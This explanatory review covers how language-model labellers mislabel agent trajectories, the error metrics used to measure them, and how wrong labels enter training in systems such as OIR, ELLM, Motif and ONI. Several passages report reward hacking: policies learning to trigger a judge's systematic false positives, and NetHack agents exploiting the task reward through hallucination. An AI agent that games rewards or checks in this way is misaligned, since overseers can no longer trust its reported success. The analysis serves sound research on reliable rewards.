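# How Language Models Mislabel Agent Behaviour, and What Wrong Labels Do to Training

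## What an automatic labeller does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program that works on a task step by step, for example by controlling a video game character, steering a robot arm or clicking through web pages. A trajectory, or run, is the record of what the agent observed and did, in order, during one attempt. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. To improve the policy, developers need to know things such as what happened in a run or whether the agent reached the goal. Increasingly, they get this information from another model, the labeller. It is usually a large language model, which reads the run as text, or a vision-language model, which also takes images or video.

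Labelling runs by hand is slow and expensive. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents, which is enough to test a labeller, but training uses far more. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot on ten long tasks, using 512 new attempts in each of 40 training steps, or 20,480 in all. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.) A simulator can check success automatically because it stores the position of every object. There is no such record for objects on a real table, and a shopping site has no record of what the user wanted.

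Programmers can also write a check for each task, but these checks are brittle. Lù and colleagues describe an agent asked to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered correctly in a full sentence, but the check rejected the answer because it was not exactly "Acadia National Park". *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks also go out of date when an app updates or its online content changes. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade computer-use agents, attributes the turn to automatic labellers to the volume of work, which neither hand-written checks nor human annotators can cover.

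### One run, four labels

Take an invented run. A robot arm receives the instruction "put the cup in the drawer".

1. The arm hangs over a table. The cup stands on the table and the drawer is shut.
2. The arm pulls the drawer open.
3. The gripper closes on the cup and lifts it.
4. The arm holds the cup above the open drawer.
5. The arm sets the cup down on the table, just beside the drawer, and time runs out.

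A labeller can produce a **description** of a run, such as "open the drawer and set the cup beside it". Because the description is phrased as a command, it also works as an instruction that the agent carried out in that run.

An automatic labeller can state a **preference** between two moments. Given the goal and the images from moments 1 and 4, it should pick moment 4. A preference gives only an order, so developers usually train a second network to assign scores that match this order, and those scores guide the policy. An error is an inverted pair. For example, the labeller might rank moment 5 above moment 4 because the cup is at rest and close to the drawer.

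A **similarity score** doesn't require a written answer. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, or vector, and another does the same for the instruction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which approaches 1 as their directions align. The score might be 0.22 at moment 1 and 0.30 at moment 5, but 0.30 doesn't show whether the cup is inside the drawer or next to it. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, used a threshold in a survival game, comparing an instruction with an encoding of each game step. They warn that a low threshold may reward partial completion.

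The last kind is a **success verdict**, and a labeller that gives verdicts is called a judge. The correct verdict on this run is failure, but a judge that sees only the final image, taken from an angle where the cup seems to stand in the drawer, may well return success.

Using the description as a new instruction is a form of hindsight relabelling, which is older than language-model labellers. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, using the example of a hockey player who misses the net to the right. A standard learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the shot, even though the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each run at least twice, once with its original goal and again with goals that the run did reach. This is legitimate because the goal influences which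 actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" shows the effect of relabelling on a toy problem. Each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but solved it up to 50 bits when trained with relabelled runs.

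In that work the new goal was always true. For a robot pushing a box, a goal was a position, and the program read off where the box had ended up. A goal stated in language can be wrong because, as Xu and colleagues note, nobody observes which instruction a run satisfied, and a model has to infer it from the robot's behaviour. In one example from *CAST* (2025), a project that captions recordings of driving robots, the model wrote "Move along the pathway toward the building" for a robot that left the path to reach the building.

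### How a label enters training

In supervised learning, the policy copies runs, and the labels determine which runs it copies or which instruction it learns to associate with them. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a filtering loop: collect runs with the current policy, keep those that reached the goal, and retrain on the kept runs. These accumulate from round to round, so if a judge does the filtering, each of its false successes stays in the training set permanently. When the labels are descriptions, the policy learns to produce the recorded actions when given the description as an instruction. If the labeller had captioned the run above "put the cup in the drawer", the policy would learn that these words mean putting the cup next to the drawer.

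In reinforcement learning, the label is the reward, which training teaches the policy to increase. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives an attempt's weight as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge accepts two of eight attempts, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If one of the accepted attempts was really a failure, it gets the same weight as the real success.

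The two routes are closer than they look. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes supervised training on good runs as the maximisation of

Σ μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ),

where the sum covers only runs τ with a positive reward R(τ), μ(τ) is the run's share of the data and π(τ) is the probability that the policy assigns to it. With rewards of 1 for accepted runs and 0 for the rest, this is plain imitation of whatever the judge accepted.

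When the judge rejects a good run, filtering wastes it by dropping it from the data. GRPO instead gives it a negative weight, which makes the policy less likely to repeat something it did right.

### Counting the errors

A labeller makes a false positive when it credits the agent with something the agent did not do, and a false negative when it misses something the agent did. For a judge, the false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. The true positive rate is the share of successful runs that it accepts, which is 1 minus the false negative rate.

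These rates describe how the judge treats successes and failures separately. Someone training on the accepted runs cares about precision, the share of those runs that are successes. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are successes. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% labels 1,000 runs from a policy that succeeds in 200 of them. It accepts 160 of the 200 successes and 160 of the 800 failures. It labels 800 of the 1,000 runs correctly, yet half of the runs it accepts are failures. The table also shows the same judge's results for a weaker policy and a stronger one.

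| | 50 runs succeed | 200 runs succeed | 600 runs succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes accepted | 40 | 160 | 480 |
| Successes rejected | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Failures accepted | 190 | 160 | 80 |
| Failures rejected | 760 | 640 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 17% | 50% | 86% |
| Youden's index | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

So if a judge's error rates stay constant, the data it accepts contains the highest share of failures when the policy is weakest. Reducing false positives can also raise precision more than reducing missed successes. In the middle column, a judge that caught every success but still accepted 20% of failures would reach a precision of only 56%. Cutting the false positive rate to 10% instead, with the true positive rate left at 80%, gives 67%. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision for this reason, and none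 of the model judges they tested exceeded 70%.

Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. J is zero when the judge accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so that its verdict carries no information about whether a run succeeded. A judge that rejected every run in the middle column would be 80% accurate but have a J of zero. J is negative when the judge accepts failures at a higher rate than successes.

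J also measures how much of a real difference in success rates remains in the rates the judge reports. If a share x of runs succeeds, the judge reports a success rate of TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x), where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive from this that the judge shrinks any difference between two policies by the factor J. From the middle column of the table to the right one, true success rises by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, while the reported rate rises by 24, from 32% to 56%. J has the same effect on rewards. If each accepted run earns a reward of 1, a failed run earns 0.2 on average and a successful one 0.8. J is the difference between these averages, which is why it governs learning under some kinds of error, as Gupta and Joshi explain.

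Collot and colleagues argue that people should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and therefore ranks judges identically. Their argument is sound for comparing models, which is the use they have in mind, but it does not apply to filtering. In one of their cases, two judges look for a behaviour present in 8.3% of 1,000 responses. Judge A has a J of 0.61 and a precision of 0.32, while judge B has a J of 0.49 and a precision of 0.41. Judge A gives the more accurate comparison between models, but judge B would select a smaller training set with a lower share of false positives.

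Preference labels avoid most of this problem. Either of the two moments being compared can come first, so the correct answer is "first" about as often as "second", and Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for such comparisons.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each rater accepted at their actual rate, independently of the other. In the middle column, the judge accepts 32% of runs and 20% actually succeed, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.32 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.80, or 60.8% of runs. An observed agreement of 80% therefore gives a kappa of 0.49. Kappa changes with the base rate, as the table shows, so J is the better measure of a judge when the truth is known. Kappa is useful when there are only two sets of labels to compare, including those of human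 annotators. In Lù and colleagues' data, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs labelled twice. If both marked about 42% of those runs as successes, the experts' overall figure for that agent and set of tasks, kappa would be about 0.78. That is good agreement, but the "true" labels used to score judges still contain some disagreement.

### Errors that repeat, and labels too vague to help

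Two judges with identical rows in the table above can affect training very differently. One might accept each failed run with a probability of 20%, whatever the robot did. Another might accept every failed run that ends with the cup beside the drawer and reject all other failed runs. If a fifth of failures end that way, both judges have a false positive rate of 20%.

The first judge's errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that does not depend on the task or on the agent's output once the true outcome is fixed. The second judge's errors are systematic because they depend on what the agent did. (The paper studies language models that answer questions, where a particular word or an answer close to the right one might trigger a systematic error.) A policy cannot learn to exploit random errors, because every kind of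 failure receives the same undeserved average reward, so the random error rate stays the same during training. With the second judge, the policy can learn to put the cup beside the drawer. As it does so more often, more of its failures are the kind that this judge accepts, and the false positive rate rises above the 20% measured before training.

In reward exploitation, the policy acquires a behaviour because the labeller's false positives reward it. Not every systematic error has this effect. The policy has to trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour, and some errors occur on particular tasks regardless of what the agent does.

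Descriptions are harder to score than verdicts because a sentence can be partly right, or true but useless. "Open the drawer and put the cup in it" gets the drawer right and the cup wrong, and the scorer has to decide whether that counts as one error or half of one. Xu and colleagues list "overly generic" instructions beside incorrect ones as a source of noise, and observe that a vision-language model asked to describe a run will usually produce some instruction even when the robot moved only by accident. "The robot moved its arm" is true of the run with the cup and of nearly every other run. A policy trained on that sentence learns no link between words and behaviour, but a reviewer who checked only for truth would find almost no mistakes in a labeller that wrote it every time.

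## Instructions written for game runs after the fact

Games are convenient for studying written labels because their code records exactly what the player has done. Zhang and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, where the player gathers wood and stone, crafts tools, fights zombies, and has to eat, drink and sleep. The game has 22 achievements, from "collect wood" to "collect diamond", and normally signals when the player completes one. During training, the researchers switched these signals off and used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to read the log of each run and write instructions that the player appeared to have completed. This method is called Open-ended Instruction Relabeling (OIR).

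### From log to reward

In each round of training, 64 copies of the game each advance by 128 steps, and OIR turns the 64 logs into text. For each step, one sentence lists the object in front of the player, whatever is nearby, the inventory, and the player's health, food, drink and energy, followed by the player's action. Qwen3-8B then reads each log and lists the completed instructions. A full training run of ten million steps produces about 78,000 logs.

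The prompt lists the game's resources, tools and creatures, but it doesn't include the materials each tool requires or explain how to tell from the log that a crafting attempt failed. The model may not write instructions about movement. It should write short instructions such as "collect stone", and longer ones that include a purpose, such as "Make tools for collecting the iron".

Qwen3-8B does not decide whether a run earns a reward for an instruction. A similarity score does that, an idea that Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had introduced with a system called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). The reward at step t is the cosine similarity between the encoded game step and the encoded instruction:

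r_t = cos( f_state(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), f_instr(i) ),

where o_t and o_{t+1} are the observations before and after the action a_t, and i is the instruction. The first time r_t exceeds a threshold δ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.9, the attempt counts as a success and ends. So each run gets a sentence from one model and a verdict on that sentence from another.

The new instructions also become the agent's next tasks. They go into a buffer that holds ten, and whenever an attempt ends, the agent receives one of the ten at random. A bad instruction therefore affects later runs as well as the one it came from, because the agent receives it for about a tenth of new attempts while it stays in the buffer.

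### Causes and remedies

Zhang and colleagues say a model may write misleading instructions because it has little information about the particular environment and because it handles long logs badly. The problem with long logs is much clearer in browser and desktop sessions. They address misleading instructions directly by adding instructions generated by rules, but they do not specify the rules or how many of the instructions come from them. A rule could be as simple as adding "collect stone" whenever the stone count in the inventory goes up. Such a label is always true, but the agent only gets labels for events that a programmer thought of, a limitation that open-ended labels are meant to remove.

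They also define what a good replacement instruction would be. Let s_{t+1} be the state of the game after step t, i_orig the instruction that the agent was following, and i′ a candidate from the language model. The candidate is effective if

V_{i′}(s_{t+1}) > V_{i_orig}(s_{t+1}).

Here V_i(s) is the reward that a perfect player with instruction i could expect from state s onwards, where each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. Nobody can compute this, because it requires a perfect player and the true reward for every possible instruction. The language model is used because those true rewards are unavailable. In practice, it proposes candidate instructions, and the similarity score and the buffer determine which are selected.

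OIR prioritises the instructions in its buffer by comparing each one's mean return (the average reward from attempts at it) with a low and a high threshold. Instructions between the two thresholds (on the "learning boundary") come first, because the agent sometimes completes them and so has most to gain from practice. Those at or below the low threshold ("failing") come next, and those above the high threshold ("mastered") come last.

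The rule as written may not have the intended effect. New instructions overwrite old ones in sorted order, and 64 logs yield at least 64 instructions for a buffer with ten places, unless many are duplicates. If OIR writes the whole sorted list into the buffer, only the last ten remain, and those are the mastered ones. This reading fits the paper's statement that the front of the list has "higher eviction priority". But the stated aim is to keep the front of the list, so the program may stop after writing the first ten.

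### Two bad labels

Each time Qwen3-8B labels a run, its prompt includes a worked example with one false label and one vague one. In the example, the player walks to a tree, chops it, places a crafting table, makes a wooden pickaxe, sleeps and wakes up. The sample answer lists seven completed instructions. One is "prepare all tools to collect stone, then make stone pickaxe", although the player never touches a stone. Another, "Prepare to collect stone", is hard to call false, but it would suit almost any log from the early game.

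Suppose the model follows the example and labels a similar run "make a stone pickaxe". OIR then scores each step of the run for similarity to that instruction. If no step scores above 0.9, OIR stores the run as a failed attempt at a stone pickaxe, which is accurate, so the wrong label doesn't damage the training data. But the step that produced the wooden pickaxe may differ from the instruction by little more than one word. If it scores above 0.9, OIR rewards it, and the agent starts to learn that "stone pickaxe" means a wooden one. Similarity scores are prone to such false positives, and the error is systematic because every wooden pickaxe made under that instruction would earn the same reward.

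Either way, the instruction becomes a candidate for the buffer. Its being false no longer matters there, because an instruction that misdescribes a past run can still be a good task for the next one. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, is one of the 22 achievements. If the agent can't do it yet, the instruction's mean return stays near zero and the instruction counts as failing.

"Prepare to collect stone" causes a different problem if the encoder places many ordinary steps close to it, such as any step with stone in view. The agent then succeeds within moments, whatever it does, and learns nothing about the task described. Because the mean return is high, OIR classes the instruction as mastered and moves it to the back of the order. The instruction is then removed from the buffer if OIR keeps the front of the order, but stays if OIR keeps the back. OIR would presumably treat a reworded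 version, such as "get ready to mine stone", as a new instruction and have to assess it from scratch.

The value criterion would have accepted both labels, even if someone could compute it. Suppose the agent's original instruction was to collect a diamond, and a perfect player would need 200 more steps. The instruction's value is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Making a stone pickaxe, 30 steps away, has a value of about 0.74, although the player has not made one. Preparing to collect stone, the vaguest of the three instructions, has the highest value, nearly 1. The criterion favours instructions that are easy to complete from the current state onwards, whether or not the run completed them.

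An earlier system, described in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), checked labels more strictly. It used ChatGPT to relabel 25-step runs of a text-based cooking game. ChatGPT lists up to ten goals that the player reached and the exact step at which the player reached each one. In response to a separate prompt, it then judges whether the player really reached those goals, and in the first phase of training the agent practises only goals that pass. Under these rules, a labeller that claimed a stone pickaxe would have to give the step where it appeared. OIR uses neither step numbers nor a second prompt. However, ChatGPT checks its own work in the earlier system, so a misconception about the game may well survive both prompts.

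### What the agent learned

Zhang and colleagues used the game's achievement signals to evaluate the trained agent, so wrong labels could not inflate the results. Averaged over three training runs, the agent's mean success rate across the 22 original instructions was 33.1%. It completed about ten different instructions, counting any with a success rate above zero, while every baseline completed fewer than four. If ten instructions account for the whole 33.1%, the agent succeeds at those ten about 73% of the time. It placed a crafting table in 95.8% of attempts, defeated a zombie in 87.8% and made a wooden pickaxe in 76.6%, and no baseline mastered any of these.

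One of the baselines trained on the game's true achievement signals, with a reward of 1 for the instructed achievement and 0 for everything else. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an approximate upper bound, yet it finished far below OIR, probably because its rewards were accurate but very rare. An agent told to collect a diamond gets no reward for the wood, table and pickaxes it needs first, while OIR rewards some of these steps. The result shows that frequent, roughly correct rewards can work better than rare, exact ones, but it is little evidence of how often the labels were right.

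The researchers also reworded each instruction six times, three times simply and three times more elaborately. OIR stayed ahead of the baselines on both kinds. The baselines scored about the same on the rewordings as on the originals, but only because their agents did the same few things whatever the instruction said.

On "wake up", the baseline with true rewards succeeded in 90.5% of attempts and OIR did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small buffer, from which rare instructions disappear before the agent has practised them enough. That is plausible, but a similarity score that misses the event would produce the same result. Waking up is a change in the player's status rather than a named action, so the text of that step may not resemble the words "wake up". Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

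They did vary the threshold δ. With a low threshold, rewards came often and the agent learned faster at first, but it then did worse on harder instructions, as the warning about partial completion suggests. A high threshold slowed early learning but made the rewards more reliable. The experiment tested only the similarity score. A stricter threshold doesn't make Qwen3-8B's sentences truer or less vague, though it may stop some of the false ones from producing rewards.

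Zhang and colleagues show that OIR's instructions cover a wider range of meanings than ELLM's, but invented events also widen that range. They did not measure how many of Qwen3-8B's instructions were true, and they did not train an agent without the rule-based instructions, so their results don't show whether the language model was a good labeller or whether the rules supplied most of the reliable labels.

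### Goals suggested in advance

For ELLM, Du and colleagues did count errors, in Crafter, the game on which Craftax-Classic is based. Before the agent acts, their language model, OpenAI's Codex, reads a description of what the agent sees and carries, and suggests goals. A captioning program then describes each step, and the agent earns a reward if the caption is similar enough to any of the suggested goals. Each goal can earn a reward only once per attempt.

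Codex proposes goals instead of describing events, so its errors are bad suggestions rather than false statements. Du and colleagues classified each suggestion as good, unsuited to the situation ("mine stone" without a pickaxe), against common sense ("mine grass") or not allowed by the game ("make path"). They also classified the goals that later earned rewards. The main prompt contained seven example goals. In a second experiment, they replaced it with a prompt that had longer written guidance and only two examples.

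| | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, two examples | Rewarded, two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Ignores the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The game filters out impossible goals, because no step ever matches them, but it does not filter out silly ones. ELLM counted an action as done if the agent attempted it while facing the right object, so the agent could earn a reward for trying to mine grass. A third of the rewarded goals were of this kind.

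With the main prompt, the agent unlocked about six achievements per attempt. An agent with perfect goals and rewards unlocked nine, and agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three. With the two-example prompt, the share of good suggestions fell by almost half, but the agent explored about as well as before. So in this game a policy can do well even when more than half of its labels are poor, and OIR's good results are weak evidence that its labels were accurate. The limit of one reward per goal probably explains much of why poor labels did so little harm. When Du and colleagues removed the limit, the agent repeated a small set of easy goals and explored little else.

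The examples in the prompt also contributed a lot to the results. Of the ten good actions that earned rewards under the main prompt, six appeared in the prompt as examples. OIR has a similar overlap, which may be a weakness. Nine of the 22 achievements on which Zhang and colleagues tested their agent appear, in nearly the same words, among the sample instructions in Qwen3-8B's prompt. The researchers had removed such game-specific help from their version of ELLM to make the comparison fair.

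Missing labels did more lasting harm than silly ones. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and without one the player can't mine stone. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to missing knowledge of the game and warn that these gaps can keep an agent from ever learning a key skill. Labelling after the fact helps because if the player makes a wooden pickaxe by accident, the log records it and the labeller only has to notice it. OIR's agent did learn to make one, although the tool also appeared in the prompt, which must have helped too.

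Captions can also hide an event. In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues used a captioning program that read the game's internal data and made no mistakes. In one, they replaced it with a network trained on 847 human captions and 900 artificial ones. The reward then missed 11% of achievements on average, and it missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result ("You collected a sapling from the ground") rather than the action. It also credited the agent with achievements that only shared words with the real one. The agent's performance dropped somewhat but remained fairly good.

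Some evidence suggests that accuracy matters when the task leaves less room for error. Du and colleagues also tested ELLM on tidying a simulated house, where a language model decided which places were right for each object. It identified 86% and 88% of the correct places in two of the tasks, and 50% and 67% in the other two. Agents succeeded much more often during pretraining on the first two tasks. Four tasks are too few to establish a relationship, and some of the errors were disagreements about taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living room table.

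### How well models read logs

If models mislabel agent behaviour because they lack information about the environment, they should misread logs from an unnamed environment and read them well once they have the rules. Experiments support the first prediction more than the second.

Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, gave a model logs from seven small environments without names, descriptions, rewards or any sign of when an attempt had ended. In five of them, an agent moves around a grid, and each kind of object appears as a number. The model worked out the format of the observations and the roles of the actions in all five. In one, it usually recognised which numbers stood for a key, a closed door and an open door, because picking up the key and opening the door changed the numbers in a recognisable way. In another,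 it never recognised lava as dangerous, because the log did not show what happens to an agent that steps into it.

The model's most consistent mistake was to take the agent's marker for a piece of scenery, a door or the goal. The view moves with the agent, so the marker stays in the same place in every observation and looks like a fixed object. This would be a serious error for a labeller, which can't say what the agent did without knowing which object is the agent. Six and colleagues judged the answers qualitatively, on three sets of logs per environment, so the result shows that this kind of error occurs but not how often.

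OIR's logs avoid this mistake because they are in plain English, name every object and describe the scene from the player's position. But they share the other gap, because Zhang and colleagues removed the achievement signals. The labeller therefore has to infer from the inventory whether crafting worked.

Six and colleagues also measured how much a description of the environment helps, though for a different task. Their system, Pinductor, has a language model write a program that simulates the environment, and a planner then uses the program to choose actions. Without a description, the mean reward fell from 0.59 to zero in the lava environment and from 0.43 to 0.13 in one with four rooms. In a block-stacking task, none of the 780 example steps showed what happens when the gripper pushes against the end of the row, so the model had to guess. It sometimes guessed wrongly that the gripper reappears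 at the other end, and every test run with such a program earned no reward.

Model size also made a large difference. In the lava environment, Pinductor succeeded in 10% of attempts with Qwen3 14B and 83% with the stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus. OIR's labeller, Qwen3-8B, is smaller than Qwen3 14B. This is a reason to check OIR's labels, but it doesn't show how accurate they are, because writing a simulator is harder than listing what a player did.

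Supplying the rules does not solve the problem, at least for older models. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 the task description, the meaning of every number and action, and the equations of motion, then asked them to predict what a trained agent would do next. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the best model predicted which of three possible actions the agent would take 87% of the time. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, the best model was right 65% of the time.

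Predicting the effects of actions was much harder. The models had to say whether each number describing the state would rise, fall or stay the same. In MountainCar, which has two numbers, they got both right 31% to 41% of the time. In Acrobot, which has six, they got all six right less than 0.5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for blind guessing. So a model can have a fair idea of what an agent is trying to do but almost no idea of what its actions accomplish, and a labeller needs to know what the actions accomplish more than what the agent is trying to do.

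Lu and colleagues also had the models judge proposed actions in MountainCar at 50 steps, and counted the errors in their explanations.

| Error | Example | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Fear of overshooting the flag, when passing it is fine | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Logic | Doubt about pushing right because the car is not yet at the goal on the right | 5 | 19 | 4 |
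| History | A claim that the agent had been pushing right, after three pushes to the left | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Physics | A belief that a car coasting uphill keeps its momentum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | A change from −0.408 to −0.410 taken for movement to the right | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Missing information | No awareness that the car must first back up the left slope | 9 | 10 | 13 |

Errors about the task and missing information make up 87 of the 175. Zhang and colleagues would expect these errors from a model with little information about the environment, yet the description was in the prompt. It did help, since predictions generally got worse when Lu and colleagues removed the task description or the equations. The other half of the errors are failures to read the log or reason about it. The claim about pushing right is the most worrying for labelling, because it misstates the agent's past actions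 even though the correct answer was a few lines earlier.

Newer models still have some of the same trouble. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete set of formal rules, the starting state, a list of possible goals (14 on average) and some or all of an agent's actions. The models had to pick the agent's goal. The researchers compared them with an older program based on landmarks, which are actions that any agent pursuing a given goal must take. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that appear in the log and picks the highest. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal was among the top answers, with ties allowed.

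| | 10% of actions shown | All actions shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole log than with a tenth of it. It seems to have guessed from the goals that agents in such settings usually have, making little use of the evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the main limit is combining a growing list of observations, rather than knowledge of the domain. GPT-OSS-20B combines them well despite being fairly small, so the weakness isn't common to all language models. Qwen 3.5-9B, which is close in size to OIR's labeller and a generation newer, did very badly, but in most cases it gave no usable answer rather than a wrong one. It returned only 0.3 goals per problem on average.

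Missing information therefore explains some wrong labels, but not all of them. A labeller with all the rules can still lose track of what happened, and a larger prompt won't fix that. When an event has known requirements, a program can fix it by checking the run for them. In Craftax-Classic, making a stone pickaxe takes five steps, or landmarks, in order: collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone and make the stone pickaxe. The run in OIR's prompt contains three of these five, for a score of 0.6, and all three landmarks for a wooden pickaxe, for a score of 1, so the program would choose the wooden pickaxe as the label. It could not score "prepare to collect stone", which has no definite landmarks.

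## Preferences between game moments used as rewards

A program that checks for landmarks needs a list of them, and for many games nobody has written one. Collecting preferences instead requires only that a language model choose the better of two moments.

### From choices to scores

The second network, which turns preferences into scores, is called a reward model. Developers sample pairs of moments from recorded play, collect the labeller's choices, and train the reward model to give every moment s a score σ(s) that reproduces them. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that the labeller picks moment b over moment a is

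P(b over a) = exp σ(b) / (exp σ(a) + exp σ(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(σ(b) − σ(a)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices the labeller made. Some systems allow a tie, which counts as half a choice in each direction.

The formula's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. But an agent that earns 10 extra points per step has a reason to prolong the game, so developers usually rescale the scores, for example to a mean of zero, before using them as rewards.

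The reward model is necessary because labellers are slow. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) trained agents for two billion steps at up to 30,000 steps per second. Their labeller, Llama 3.1 8B, could process about 810,000 game messages in that time, or 0.04% of the total.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that takes tens of thousands of steps or more to win. It prints short messages about events, such as a monster's attack or the player's arrival on a new level, and *Motif* (2023) introduced a system that builds a reward from these messages. Llama 2 70B labelled the messages by comparing them in pairs. It ranked a message about a staircase above "It's solid stone", since stairs lead deeper into the dungeon, and rated "It's solid stone" and a blank message as equal. The choice of labeller mattered,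 as another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

Agents trained on Motif's reward together with the game's own reward made progress on tasks where, according to *Motif*, no earlier agent had made any without demonstrations. But the messages came from an agent that had already trained for a billion steps on the game's score. Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, removes this requirement by labelling the new agent's own messages as that agent learns.

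ONI's labeller receives only the current message, which may be blank, while the agent's network also receives the map around the player and statistics such as health, experience and hunger. "You kill the goblin!" therefore reads the same to the labeller whether the player is healthy or about to die. The prompt also labels "You hear someone counting money" as extremely helpful because gold must be near, although the player did nothing to cause the sound.

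Zheng and colleagues compared three versions of ONI. In one, the labeller ranks pairs of messages, as in Motif. In the other two, it marks single messages as helpful or unhelpful. One of these looks up the stored labels, and the other trains a classifier that extends them to new messages. All three versions divide the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in that attempt. The second identical message earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so an agent gains little from repeating one event, whether or not its label is right.

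The learned reward helped most where the game's own reward was rare. Three of the four test tasks give a reward only when the player reaches a distant target, either a character called the Oracle or the stairs on the third or fourth level. Agents trained on the task reward alone failed completely at these, while all versions of ONI made clear progress. On the fourth task, which rewards every increase in the game's score, the task reward alone worked reasonably well. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle task. Ranking had no clear advantage over single labels, possibly because few distinct messages appear early in the game.

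Success at the Oracle task is also less reliable evidence than it looks. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, a post by D'Oro, one of Motif's developers, describes agents that learned to exploit the task reward through hallucination, a condition in which the game shows creatures as something else. This happened only with some wordings of the prompt, and only when training combined Motif's reward with the task reward, although each alone produced acceptable behaviour. A commenter who had spoken with D'Oro explained that the language model's reward had made the agent more capable in general, and reinforcement learning then found the exploit. So the flaw was in the task's programmed check, not in the language model's labels.

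The choice of pairs can matter as much as the accuracy of the labels. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before sampling pairs, the ranking version failed to learn. Keeping the duplicates solved the problem. Removing them had left about 70,000 distinct messages, so each one, including the blank message, appeared in roughly one pair in 35,000. The agent sees the blank message constantly, and Zheng and colleagues suspect its score was too unreliable.

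Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They trained agents on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot arms. Agents with preference rewards scored 89.93 on average, compared with 86.3 for agents with rewards designed by people. For the robot result, the researchers had fine-tuned the labeller on captioned images. Before fine-tuning, its reward led to a success rate of only 15% on one of the robot tasks.

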